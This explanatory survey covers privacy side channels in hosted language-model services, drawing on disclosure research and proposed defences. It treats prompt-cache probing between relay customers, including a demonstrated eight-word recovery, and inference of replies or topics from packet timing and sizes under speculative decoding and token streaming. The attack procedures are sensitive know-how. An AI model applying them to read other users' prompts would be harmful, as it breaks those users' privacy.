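The public instructions for coding agents are usually long enough on their own to be cached. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each begins with between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that are the same on every run, more than the 1,024 that OpenAI requires for caching. Only two of the 17 contain anything that changes between runs, such as a folder name, and in both it comes near the end.

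### Five gateways and their default settings

Anyone can set up a relay with open-source gateway software. Sun and colleagues ran five such programs: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. All five can give each customer a separate key, but by default none uses the customer's identity to choose a provider account for a request. They choose by model, provider or customer group, and spread requests over all the accounts that qualify.

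Buying ten provider accounts doesn't keep an operator's customers apart without further configuration. Three of the five programs choose an account separately for each request, so each customer's text gradually reaches all ten caches.

When two customers shared one OpenAI account, all five programs produced [0, 1408, 1408, 0]. Anthropic's models produced the same pattern, [0, h, h, 0], with h between 1,066 and 1,074. Anthropic's Messages API caches a prompt only if the request enables caching, so customers who don't use caching are not exposed in this way. Google's automatic caching for Gemini produced no hits between customers in any valid test.

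The operator can configure all five programs to reserve a provider account for each customer. Sun and colleagues confirmed with NewAPI and LiteLLM that using two separate accounts changes the result to [0, 0, 1408, 0]. But these settings are easy to get wrong. In a trial with MetaAPI, a broad rule about which models a customer could use overrode the restriction meant to keep customers apart.

Even within one program, whether one customer can read another's text can depend on which model a customer chooses. Sub2API's general code for OpenAI-style requests let Bob read Alice's text, but its code for xAI's Grok models did not, because it created a separate cache identity for each customer. When one relay forwards to another, the second can also remove the separation between customers. In one test, the first relay marked each customer's requests correctly, but the second replaced the marks with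 its own, so the customers shared a cache again.

### OpenRouter and other commercial relays

In late 2025, Fahey tested whether one OpenRouter customer could detect another's random prompts. OpenRouter forwards requests through its own provider accounts by default, but customers can instead supply a key from their own account with the provider, an option called "bring your own key". The table shows the results for both setups.

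| Provider | Contacted directly | OpenRouter's account | Customer's own key through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No | Yes, in every reply that gave a count | No |
| Fireworks | No | Yes, from timing (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, in 4.8% of requests | No |

Fahey needed the cached-token count to identify leaks at two of the three providers, because the timings for Groq (p = 0.0017) and OpenAI (p = 0.61) didn't meet his threshold of 10⁻⁸. For OpenAI, 12 of 250 requests were hits. Fahey's rule required hits in more than half of the requests, but he still counted this as a leak because two random prompts can't share thousands of tokens by accident.

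Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on one OpenRouter route in 2026. Bob could read Alice's text in all five tests when both used OpenRouter's account, and in none of the five when they used separate keys. The researchers point out that this comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because a customer's own key may also change the route and the capacity available. So they ran a more controlled experiment directly on an unnamed provider, varying only the account and a cache label sent with the request. Bob got a hit in all five trials when his account and label were the same as Alice's, and in none when either was different.

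To see how common the problem was, they took the 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 between 26 July and 1 August 2026:

- 12 models allowed reads between accounts on at least one route.
- One did not on the route they tested.
- 11 gave inconclusive results.
- Four were left untested.

Of the 13 models with a clear result, 12 leaked. Those 12 carried 33.7 per cent of the tokens sent to the 28 models and 7.1 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. These percentages measure how popular the models are, not how much traffic is exposed, because all of a model's tokens count even if only one of its routes leaks. The totals also include tokens from customers who use their own keys. Sun and colleagues used only one pair of accounts, and another pair might have reached different provider accounts.

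They found reads between customers at five other relays. At two of these, which use Sub2API, Bob got a hit in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid tests. A relay that spreads requests over several provider accounts could produce such low rates, because Bob gets a hit only when the relay picks the account that holds Alice's text. In an experiment with two provider keys, Bob got a hit in all three trials where the gateway picked the same key for both customers and in none of the three where it picked different keys. An attacker could therefore keep trying until the keys match.

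### Recovering eight words

On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues went beyond membership and recovered text the attacker didn't have. The victim's account sent a Grok model about 960 words that the attacker knew, followed by eight that the attacker didn't. Each of the eight was one of four possible single-token words, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. That is 16 bits of information, less than in four random lower-case letters.

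The attacker tried all four words at each position and looked for the one that raised the cached-token count. At the first position the results were:

| Word | Cached tokens after the victim's opening | Cached tokens after the comparison opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| genius | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 |
| bone | 1,127 | 1,141 | −14 |
| picnic | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 |
| kitchen | 1,126 | 1,141 | −15 |

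"Bone" was correct, and it matched one more token of the victim's text than the other words did. The comparison opening had the same length and structure but started with different random words, so the victim had never sent it. It showed what count the attacker's own requests would produce alone, since these also enter the cache. Sun and colleagues then repeated the whole attack without the victim's text, and all four words scored −15. When they reviewed three apparent successes from earlier experiments, they found that the attacker's own cached requests could have produced all of them.

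The attacker chose correctly at all eight positions, using 16 requests per position, or 128 in total. Including the repetition and two requests from the victim, the experiment used 258 requests and lasted about 54 seconds.

The main reason the recovery was so small is that the attacker had a list of only four words. The procedure uses three requests for each candidate and four checks at each position, so for n positions and a candidate words it needs

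requests = n × (3a + 4).

With a public dictionary of 2,048 words, eight positions would take 8 × 6,148 = 49,184 requests. At the experiment's pace, this would take nearly three hours, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout. An attacker who accepts more mistakes could skip some checks.

The attack also depends on the provider reporting matches to the exact token. In a calibration test of 11 Grok models on one relay, only one showed clean single-token steps throughout, four did so on only part of the test, and two reported blocks of 128 tokens. In a simulation with the 2,048-word dictionary, an attacker given the correct preceding words could identify all 192 unknown words from exact counts, but only about 96 when the counts were multiples of two and 16 or 17 when they were multiples of eight.

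An attacker can't use OpenAI's exact counts on newer models to confirm a guess one word at a time, because the server looks for matches only at certain points in a prompt, by default the ends of messages. The attacker has to guess all the text correctly up to a point where the victim's request stored an entry.

Finally, the attack works only if every request reaches a server that holds the cached text. Sun and colleagues tried two further attacks with eight candidate words per position. The right word stood out at all seven positions they tested. But in each attack, one request for a wrong word missed the cache completely, and the program stopped because it could no longer compare the candidates fairly. They found no commercial service on which they could reliably recover arbitrary text. They warn against treating these obstacles as protection, because a provider may change its routing or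 reporting at any time without considering what that reveals.

### More customers than caches

A relay can isolate customers from each other by giving each one a separate cache at the provider, but only if the provider supplies enough caches. If a relay has N customers and can obtain fewer than N caches, at least two customers must share one, whatever the software or settings.

D is often small. Sun and colleagues collected the documented limits:

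| Type of access | What has its own cache | How many a relay can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | An organisation | More only on request to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's API | A workspace | 100 per organisation |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | An organisation | One per organisation |
| A consumer subscription | The subscription | One per account |

At OpenAI, a reseller can't give customers separate caches by creating extra API keys, because keys and projects within one organisation share its cache. At Anthropic, workspaces also share the organisation's rate limit, so adding more doesn't increase capacity. The limit for Google Cloud may be less strict than the table suggests, because Google's documentation for Anthropic's models says that each Google Cloud project has its own cache.

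Suppose a relay has 250 customers and one Anthropic organisation with 100 workspaces. The most even arrangement puts three customers in each of 50 workspaces and two in each of the other 50. A group of three contains three pairs and a group of two contains one, so 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 pairs of customers can probe each other. That is 0.6 per cent of all 31,125 pairs, but every customer shares a workspace with at least one other. With 10 million customers, each would share a workspace with about 100,000 others.

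The leak requires that two customers share a cache, that the provider caches the text, and that it sends both customers' requests to the same place. A relay can also avoid the problem by not caching, but it then loses a discount of 90 per cent or more on repeated text. To do this, it can leave out the caching instruction in requests to Anthropic, or use a setting in OpenAI's newer models that turns caching off for a request.

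### Carrying the customer's identity to the provider

The limit on D disappears if the provider accepts a label like vLLM's cache salt with each request. The relay then has to choose labels that customers can't forge. Sun and colleagues propose

label = first 128 bits of HMAC(K; customer, model, provider, policy version).

An HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key, here K, which only the relay knows. A customer's label never changes, so the customer can keep reusing cached text, but only the relay can calculate the label. With 10 million customers, the probability that any two share a label is about 10¹⁴ / 2¹²⁹, or 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

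The relay must replace any label a customer supplies. In tests on a simulated provider, the different labels that honest customers chose kept them separate on four of the five gateways. The exception was LiteLLM's chat interface, which dropped the label. A customer who deliberately copied another customer's label could read that customer's text on all five gateways.

The label also has to reach the provider with every request that reads or writes the cache, including retries after an error and requests that a second relay forwards. If the relay can't guarantee that, it should reject the request instead of sending it through a shared account.

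Sun and colleagues tried the method with NewAPI and a real OpenAI model. Bob could read Alice's text in all three trials without the relay's label, and in all three when he copied the label she had chosen. With the relay's label, he got no hits in three trials, and Alice could still reuse her own text. The relay sent the label in a field that OpenAI then described only as a way to route requests, so OpenAI had not promised to keep caches separate.

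### Sharing the public part

Complete separation is expensive when customers' prompts begin with the same long instructions. For example, a coding agent might send 8,000 tokens of public instructions followed by 500 tokens from the user. On many models, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, and storing a new one costs 1.25 times as much as normal. If the instructions are already in a shared cache, the request costs the same as 8,000 × 0.1 + 500 × 1.25 = 1,425 ordinary tokens. With separate caches, each customer's first request costs the same as 8,500 × 1.25 = 10,625 ordinary tokens.

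Sun and colleagues therefore suggest adding the label after the public text, which stays in a shared cache, while everything after the label is private to the customer. They simulated this with 5,713 requests from public chat records, each placed after the instructions of one of five coding agents. Compared with sharing everything, the split raised the cost of input by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, while complete separation multiplied it by 2.29 to 3.14. These figures are based on assumed prices and cover only the cost of tokens.

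The split has to fall on a boundary between blocks. If the provider counts in blocks of 128 tokens, a public text of 1,600 tokens ends halfway through the thirteenth block. Sharing that block would also share the customer's first 64 tokens, so the relay should share only the first 1,536 tokens of the public text.

The operator also has to know which text is public. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved public templates and treating everything else as private by default, including documents and web search results. Other customers can still test whether someone is using a shared template, as Sun and Xiao note about a similar scheme. That is harmless if the template is the published instructions of a popular coding agent, but not if it is a company's confidential system prompt.

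A label that applies to the whole request can't produce this split, because it separates the public text too. A relay could instead write the label into the prompt, directly after the public instructions. Nobody without the label could then match the text that follows. The label adds only 17 to 24 tokens, but the model processes it as part of the prompt. In tests on local models, two versions of the label reduced correctly completed tasks from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small trial with a commercial model found no such effect.

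### Responses to disclosure

Fahey first reported the leak to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of his paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code, which was private at the time. He sent an invitation but received no reply. Sun and colleagues still found reads between OpenRouter accounts in the summer of 2026. They withheld the names of the other relays because disclosure was still under way, and their paper reports no responses from relays or providers.

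OpenAI has changed its documentation since then, although it is unclear whether either paper was the reason. In August 2026 it described the cache key, a label that the sender can attach to each request, as a way to influence routing and get more cache hits. By late November it also said that the key separates cache reuse between groups of requests and helps prevent probing. A relay can therefore now separate its customers within one OpenAI account if it sets the keys itself and accepts that public instructions will be cached separately for each customer.

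## Reading speculative decoding through an encrypted connection

An attacker needs an account with the victim's provider or relay to attack a shared cache. An eavesdropper who can only watch the victim's encrypted traffic can still learn something about the reply from its pace, because speculative decoding makes a model answer faster when its text is easy to predict.

### How guessing ahead changes the pace

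In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This saves time because the large model spends most of a decode step reading its weights, so it can check several tokens in almost the same time as producing one. The server keeps the proposals that come before the first one the large model would not have chosen, and replaces that one with the large model's own token. If all the proposals are right, the same check also produces one more token. The small model affects the speed of the answer but not its content.

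In this example, the small model proposes four tokens at a time, and each word or full stop is one token. The answer so far is "You should drink plenty".

| Step | Small model's proposal | Text added to the answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | of water and rest | of water and avoid | 4 |
| 2 | alcohol and caffeine until | ibuprofen | 1 |
| 3 | until your fever has | until your kidney | 3 |
| 4 | tests come back normal | tests come back normal . | 5 |

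The server produces 13 tokens in four steps instead of 13. The groups of tokens are large where the wording is predictable and end at the words the small model guessed wrong.

If each proposal is right with probability a, and the small model makes k proposals per step, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ.

With four proposed tokens per step, a step produces an average of 4.1 tokens when the chance of accepting each proposal, a, is 0.9, and 1.9 tokens when a is 0.5. If a step takes 50 milliseconds, text arrives at 82 tokens per second in the first case and 39 in the second.

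Encryption hides the words but not when each packet arrives or roughly how much data it holds. If the server sends every token in its own packet, the four steps appear as bursts of 4, 1, 3 and 5 packets. If it sends each step's tokens together in one packet, the steps appear as packets of different sizes. Many sentences share the pattern 4, 1, 3, 5, so an eavesdropper can't work out the words from it. But over 20 steps there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible patterns, so a longer reply can be distinctive enough to match against traffic recorded from known prompts.

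### The first demonstration

Carlini and Nasr tested five speed-up methods that have public code and make the pace of generation depend on the text. They ran each method behind an encrypted connection and recorded about 100 replies to each candidate prompt. From these recordings they built a timing signature for each prompt, a statistical model of the gaps between packets that they could compare with the victim's traffic. They requested exactly 150 tokens each time so that the length of the reply would not reveal the prompt.

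The victim first asked for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order. The eavesdropper could tell the two requests apart almost perfectly with all five methods. This was an easy test, since a small model can continue a count but can't predict random numbers.

In a harder test, a simulated user asked for either medical advice or programming help, in conversations the classifier had not seen. After ten messages, the eavesdropper identified the topic correctly in 89.5 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the method, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

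Carlini and Nasr could not see which methods commercial providers used, so they compared response speeds on easy and hard requests. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 showed no difference. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10 per cent faster on easy requests, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on them. The attack's success rate rose with each version.

For GPT-3.5, the eavesdropper distinguished the two number requests with 94.7 per cent accuracy, and could label half of the cases without errors. The first attempt on Claude 3 Opus reached only 60 per cent, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token had about 150 bytes of formatting around it, so the packet's size showed how many tokens it held. After Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouped tokens, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

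They also tested the ChatGPT website. From a single reply, they could tell medical from programming questions with 79 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o. They identified a story's language from ten options about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. These results are harder to interpret, because the classifier used packet sizes as well as timing. The topic test also had only 40 questions, each repeated 20 times, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular questions.

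An eavesdropper has to keep the signatures up to date. Over a month, the signatures for Claude kept working, but those for GPT-4 gradually became less accurate. Those for GPT-3.5 worked for most of the month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

### When the attacker controls part of the prompt

Carlini and Nasr also considered an attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt and make the victim's device send it repeatedly, but can't read the prompt or the replies. Their example is a company that builds a research tool on another company's model. The tool combines a template from the tool's developer with the user's private text, and the developer sees only the timing of the traffic.

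Repetition makes the attack much more accurate. The researchers first made 100,000 timing recordings, pairing each of 1,000 possible questions with 100 different added instructions, such as a request for a short answer. When the victim's device then sent an unknown question once with each instruction, the attacker could always identify it.

To recover a secret that isn't on a list of complete prompts, the attacker adds a question about it that the large model can answer but the small model can't. In the experiment, the prompt contained a number from 1 to 1,000, and the question was whether its first digit had a certain value. The small model always proposed "no". If the large model's answer was "yes", the server had to discard the proposals, and the second token arrived later. The attacker could infer the answer from this delay without seeing the text.

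With a plainly worded question, the timing gave the right answer only 56 per cent of the time. After an automated search for better wordings, it did so 97.2 per cent of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter helper, and 99.3 per cent for a larger pair.

The attacker needs a lot of access in this setting. Most companies that control a prompt template also receive the replies, and someone who can read the replies could ask the model to repeat the secret. The experiment was also far from recovering real personal data, although Carlini and Nasr give phone and credit card numbers as examples. Testing ten values for each of a card's 16 digits takes 160 questions, and an error rate of 2.8 per cent would produce four or five wrong answers. Carlini and Nasr demonstrated this attack only on open models.

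### Counting tokens per step

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens per step instead of the delays between packets. It estimates this number from packet sizes, which don't change when the server or the network is busy.

They tested four ways of generating the proposals:

- REST looks for the latest words of the answer in a datastore, a collection of stored text, and proposes what follows them there.
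- LADE reuses short sequences of tokens that the model generated earlier.
- BiLD uses a separate small model.
- EAGLE predicts upcoming tokens from the large model's internal calculations.

The victim asked a medical chatbot one of 50 questions about diseases. The attacker had recorded up to 30 replies to each question and trained a classifier on them. The table shows how often the classifier identified the question.

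| Method | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |

At a higher temperature, the same question gets more varied answers, so the recordings match less well. REST is barely affected, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its more frequent correct proposals and steadier patterns. The four methods ran with different language models, so the table is not a fair ranking of them.

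The EAGLE result is the most relevant to current services. Samarin's *Speculative Decoding* (2026) lists a later version, EAGLE-3, among the designs that have become the industry standard. The EAGLE test was also the only one of the four run over a long-distance connection, with the server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On that connection, a classifier using only the time between packets identified 14.4 per cent of the questions at temperature 0.3, compared with 77.6 per cent using packet sizes. When the researchers simulated a busy server, the timing result fell to 6.4 per cent. Carlini and Nasr's much higher accuracies came from choosing between two very different prompts or topics, while Wei and colleagues' classifier had to choose among 50 similar questions.

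Packet size also depends on word length, so not all of this accuracy comes from speculative decoding. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, which left only the number of tokens visible. At temperature 0.3, the attack still identified about 80 per cent of the questions with BiLD and 40 to 50 per cent with LADE.

The attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the exact wording. After the researchers rephrased the victim's questions, accuracy was at most 40 per cent for REST, 20 per cent for BiLD and 18.8 per cent for LADE. They then trained the classifier on a separate list of 50 common diseases and counted a prediction as correct if the predicted disease had symptoms similar to those of the victim's. Accuracy was 35 to 36 per cent for REST and 23 to 25 per cent for the other two, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. Even these tests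 assumed that every question was about a disease, whereas an eavesdropper on ordinary traffic would also have to recognise the many conversations about something else.

### Testing what is in a datastore

With REST, a customer of the service can also learn about the datastore. Suppose it contains the sentence "The north clinic opens at seven on Mondays", and the model's answer has reached "The north clinic". REST proposes "opens at seven on". If those four words arrive as a group, the customer knows that the phrase is in the datastore, because words that REST did not find there arrive one at a time.

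Wei and colleagues used a datastore of 120,000 public chatbot conversations and asked the model for a large amount of text. The table shows how many different sequences they identified with three kinds of request.

| Request | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs with common English words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continuations of sequences already found | 35,000 | 200,000 |

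The researchers report a leak of more than 25 tokens per second, but this rate doesn't measure how much private information an attacker could obtain. The customer never sees proposals that the large model rejects, so the attack only confirms that the datastore contains phrases the model would have written anyway. It can't reveal a stored phone number that the model wouldn't have produced. Many of the sequences may also be phrases that occur in any large collection of text. The researchers recommend using only public or anonymised text in the datastore, so that it contains no private information to leak.

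The size of the groups can also reveal a provider's settings. LADE produces at most N − 1 tokens per step, where N is the length of the sequences it stores. Wei and colleagues had the model repeat one letter, which made the next tokens easy to predict, and inferred N from the largest group.

### Evidence from commercial services since 2025

*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used packet timing and sizes to infer private attributes of users of medical and financial applications. The inferences were correct 71 to 92 per cent of the time on a vLLM server and 50 to 90 per cent on ChatGPT. The attack also estimated token lengths, so these figures don't show how much speculative decoding contributed.

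Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured that contribution separately by training a classifier to recognise ten medical or ten legal topics from only the number of tokens in each group. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% |
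| vLLM, with up to three proposals | 76.5% | 60.9% |

DeepSeek uses multi-token prediction, in which the main model itself proposes the next tokens. Its tokens came in groups of one to three, and groups of three often marked the start of a new line or section, so the eavesdropper could infer part of the answer's layout. OpenAI sent exactly two tokens in 98 per cent of its packets. Zhang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Soleimani and colleagues' earlier result, and suggest that OpenAI had either changed how it generated text or rearranged the packets to hide the pattern.

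The GPT-4o result doesn't mean that the connection was private. When Zhang and colleagues added the average length of the tokens, accuracy rose to 73 per cent for medical topics and 81 per cent for legal ones. (McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recognised a sensitive topic from packet sizes and timing on 28 commercial models.)

The *NetEcho* measurements are more than a year old, and both companies have since released new models. A provider can change the pattern overnight without telling anyone, as happened with the GPT-3.5 signatures.

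### What the defences cost

Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it holds the extra ones for later intervals. The packets then arrive at the same rate regardless of the text. The empty messages have to be the same size as the real ones, and to hide the answer's length, the server has to keep sending them after the answer ends.

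Sending one message every 10 milliseconds, the defence adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50 to 300 per cent. Sending one every 80 milliseconds increases traffic by less than 10 per cent and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds on average. But one token every 80 milliseconds is only 12.5 tokens per second. A model that produces 50 tokens per second would finish a 500-token answer in 10 seconds, but the user would wait 40 seconds to receive it all. A provider with a fast model must therefore either use a short interval and accept the extra traffic, or give up the speed it gained from speculative decoding.

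Wei and colleagues tested three other defences at a temperature of 0.8. In the first, the server collects the tokens from 20 steps and sends them together. In the other two, it pads each packet with random or fixed amounts of extra data. The table shows how often the attacker still identified the question.

| Defence | REST | LADE | BiLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 49% | – |
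| Grouping 20 steps | 52% | 9% | 11% | New text appears only every 20 steps |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | 27% | 4% | 5% | 5 to 8 times as much data |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 3% | 2% | 230 times as much data |

If a step takes 50 milliseconds and 20 steps are grouped together, the user sees new text once per second, which is slow enough to notice. With REST, the attacker can still identify half of the questions, because the total for 20 steps also varies between answers.

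The factor of 230 overstates the overhead of fixed padding because it counts only the text, which averages about 4.5 bytes per packet, and leaves out the formatting. If a packet also carries 150 bytes of formatting, as each token from Claude did, padding the text to 1,024 bytes increases the total by a factor of about 7.6. However, a server that repeats the formatting for every token has to pad the formatting too, or the packet's size will still show how many tokens it holds.

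Adding a few dummy packets gives little protection. Zhang and colleagues simulated this defence for DeepSeek's API, using a classifier that relied on both the number and the length of the tokens. Its accuracy on legal topics was still 94 per cent with one dummy for every five real packets. Accuracy fell to 24 per cent with one dummy for every two real packets, and to 12 per cent, close to guessing, with one for every real packet.

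A provider can also turn speculative decoding off. This would give up the speed-ups of two to five times that Wei and colleagues cite, but the benefit can be much smaller on a busy server. Kozyrakis (2026), in *Cadence*, explains that all requests in a batch wait for the same step to finish, so checking one customer's proposals can delay everyone else. Under heavy load, SGLang's default version of speculative decoding increased the total output of a 32-billion-parameter model by only about 3 per cent and made 31 per cent of requests slower. An operator in that position would lose little output by turning it off.

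That option becomes less attractive as the software improves. Kozyrakis's own method limits how much the proposals can delay any request, and it increased output by 30 per cent under the same load. It also changes the number of proposals at each step depending on the other requests in the batch. This might make an answer's pattern harder to reproduce and so harder to recognise, but Kozyrakis designed the method for speed and did not test it against an eavesdropper.

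## Recognising the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic

Speculative decoding gives a reply an uneven rhythm, but an eavesdropper can learn about a conversation without it. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, hides what a message says but barely changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

If the server sends each token in its own packet, a longer token makes a longer packet. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from the company's own model-hosting service. In a reply about Portugal, the packet for "Port" was 95 bytes and the packet for "ug" was 93. Subtracting a constant 91 bytes from each gives the token lengths, four characters and two.

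### Recovering text from token lengths

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) turned such lengths back into text. This is difficult because many sentences fit the same lengths. Even if an eavesdropper knows the rest of "She has a ____ and a _____", at least 880 four-letter nouns fit the first gap and 905 five-letter nouns fit the second, which gives about 796,000 combinations.

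Chatbots have a predictable style, however, and often open their replies with the same phrases. Weiss and colleagues trained one language model to translate token lengths into the first sentence of a reply, and another to translate each later sentence using the previous one as context. Their training data came from a public collection of more than half a million GPT-4 conversations. The attack reconstructed 27 per cent of first sentences almost word for word and captured the topic of 53 per cent. When they trained the model on ordinary web text instead, it captured the topic of only 5 per cent. For questions on subjects missing from the training data, the attack captured the topic of 28 per cent.

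Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as capturing the topic if its similarity score was above 0.5, a lenient threshold they chose after asking 100 people to judge sample reconstructions. One reconstruction that passed was about alcohol's effect on sleep, while the original sentence was about its effect on the liver. The eavesdropper also cannot check which reconstructions are right. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models.

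Weiss and colleagues alerted the affected companies in February 2024. Most of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft, fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. Cloudflare added a field called "p" to every message and filled it with a string of random length, so that the packet's size no longer reveals the token's length. Its gateway, which forwards requests to other companies' models, pads their replies in the same way. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective now that several providers pad or batch their tokens.

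### How Whisper Leak learns one topic

Recognising the topic of a conversation requires much less information than recovering the words. Whisper Leak, the attack that McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft published in November 2025, detects only whether each conversation is about a topic the eavesdropper has chosen.

Suppose every word or comma is one token, a space belongs to the word after it, and the constant is 91 bytes. Two replies to questions about money laundering might then produce these packet sizes:

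- "Yes, money laundering is illegal": 94, 92, 97, 102, 94, 99
- "No, money laundering is never legal": 93, 92, 97, 102, 94, 97, 97

Both contain the run 92, 97, 102, 94. The eavesdropper also records the time between packets, so each reply becomes a list of sizes and gaps. A classifier trained on many such lists, some from replies on the topic and some from other replies, can learn which patterns are typical of the topic.

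McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. They used a language model to write 100 wordings of the question and sent each wording 100 times to each model they tested. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces into the questions at random so that prompt caching would not affect the timings. They trained the classifier on 80 of the 100 wordings and tested it on the other 20.

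They tested 28 commercially hosted models with three kinds of classifier and measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score roughly 50 per cent, because about half of the test conversations were on the topic.

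The best classifier scored at least 98 per cent on 13 of the 28 models according to the paper's detailed results, or 17 according to its text. The table shows how much sizes and timings each contributed for six of the models, using the same kind of classifier for all of them.

| Model | Tokens per packet | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
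| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft Azure | 1.0 | 81.3% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 78.3% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the sizes carried nearly all the information. Sizes and timings were about equally useful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose packets held several tokens, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. The two rows for GPT-4o mini show that the leak also depends on how a provider delivers the text. Raising the temperature did not significantly reduce accuracy on the one model where McDonald and Bar Or tested it. Collecting more training data for that model increased accuracy.

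The task was easier than recognising a broad subject such as financial crime, because all 100 wordings asked much the same thing and the unrelated questions covered subjects such as rainbows and coding courses. McDonald and Bar Or report no separate test on similar questions, such as whether tax evasion is illegal, which might produce similar replies. They tested only conversations containing a single question, though they expect longer ones to reveal more.

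### Finding one conversation in 10,000

About half of the test conversations were on the chosen topic, but on a real network such conversations would be rare. Suppose an internet provider monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are about the topic, and its classifier flags half of those 100. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of the other 999,900 conversations that the classifier flags by mistake.

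| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Even a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 100 unrelated conversations would be wrong about 199 of every 200 conversations it flagged. For most of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000.

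McDonald and Bar Or used their test results to project precision at this ratio of one to 10,000. For 17 of the 28 models, they report 100 per cent precision when the classifier is set to catch 20 per cent of the target conversations. For eight of those models, precision stayed at 100 per cent when the classifier caught half. For OpenAI's o1-mini, it dropped from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the share caught rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

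The drop is so large because the test set was small. A single false positive among about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce a precision of 10.5 per cent. That error rate means about 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against an average of 0.5 correct ones, so about 10.5 per cent of alarms would be correct. The reported 100 per cent therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms on the test questions, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, fewer than 4 per cent of the alarms would be correct even if the classifier caught half of the target conversations. To show that the rate was below 0.001 per cent, the researchers would have needed to test about 300,000 unrelated conversations without an error. In their account for Microsoft, McDonald and Bar Or call the precision figures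 projections, limited by the amount and variety of their data.

Whether surveillance is practical also depends on what the observer does with an alarm. If 4 per cent of alarms are correct, the observer has narrowed the search from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 25. An alarm this unreliable would be useless as proof, but a government could use it to choose whom to watch more closely. Most of those people would have said nothing about the topic. Waiting for several alarms from the same person would remove many random errors, but not those caused by a habit, such as regularly asking about a similar subject.

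### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The table shows the AUPRC for GPT-4o mini, which they chose for their summary because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Without | With | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger pieces |
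| Injecting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

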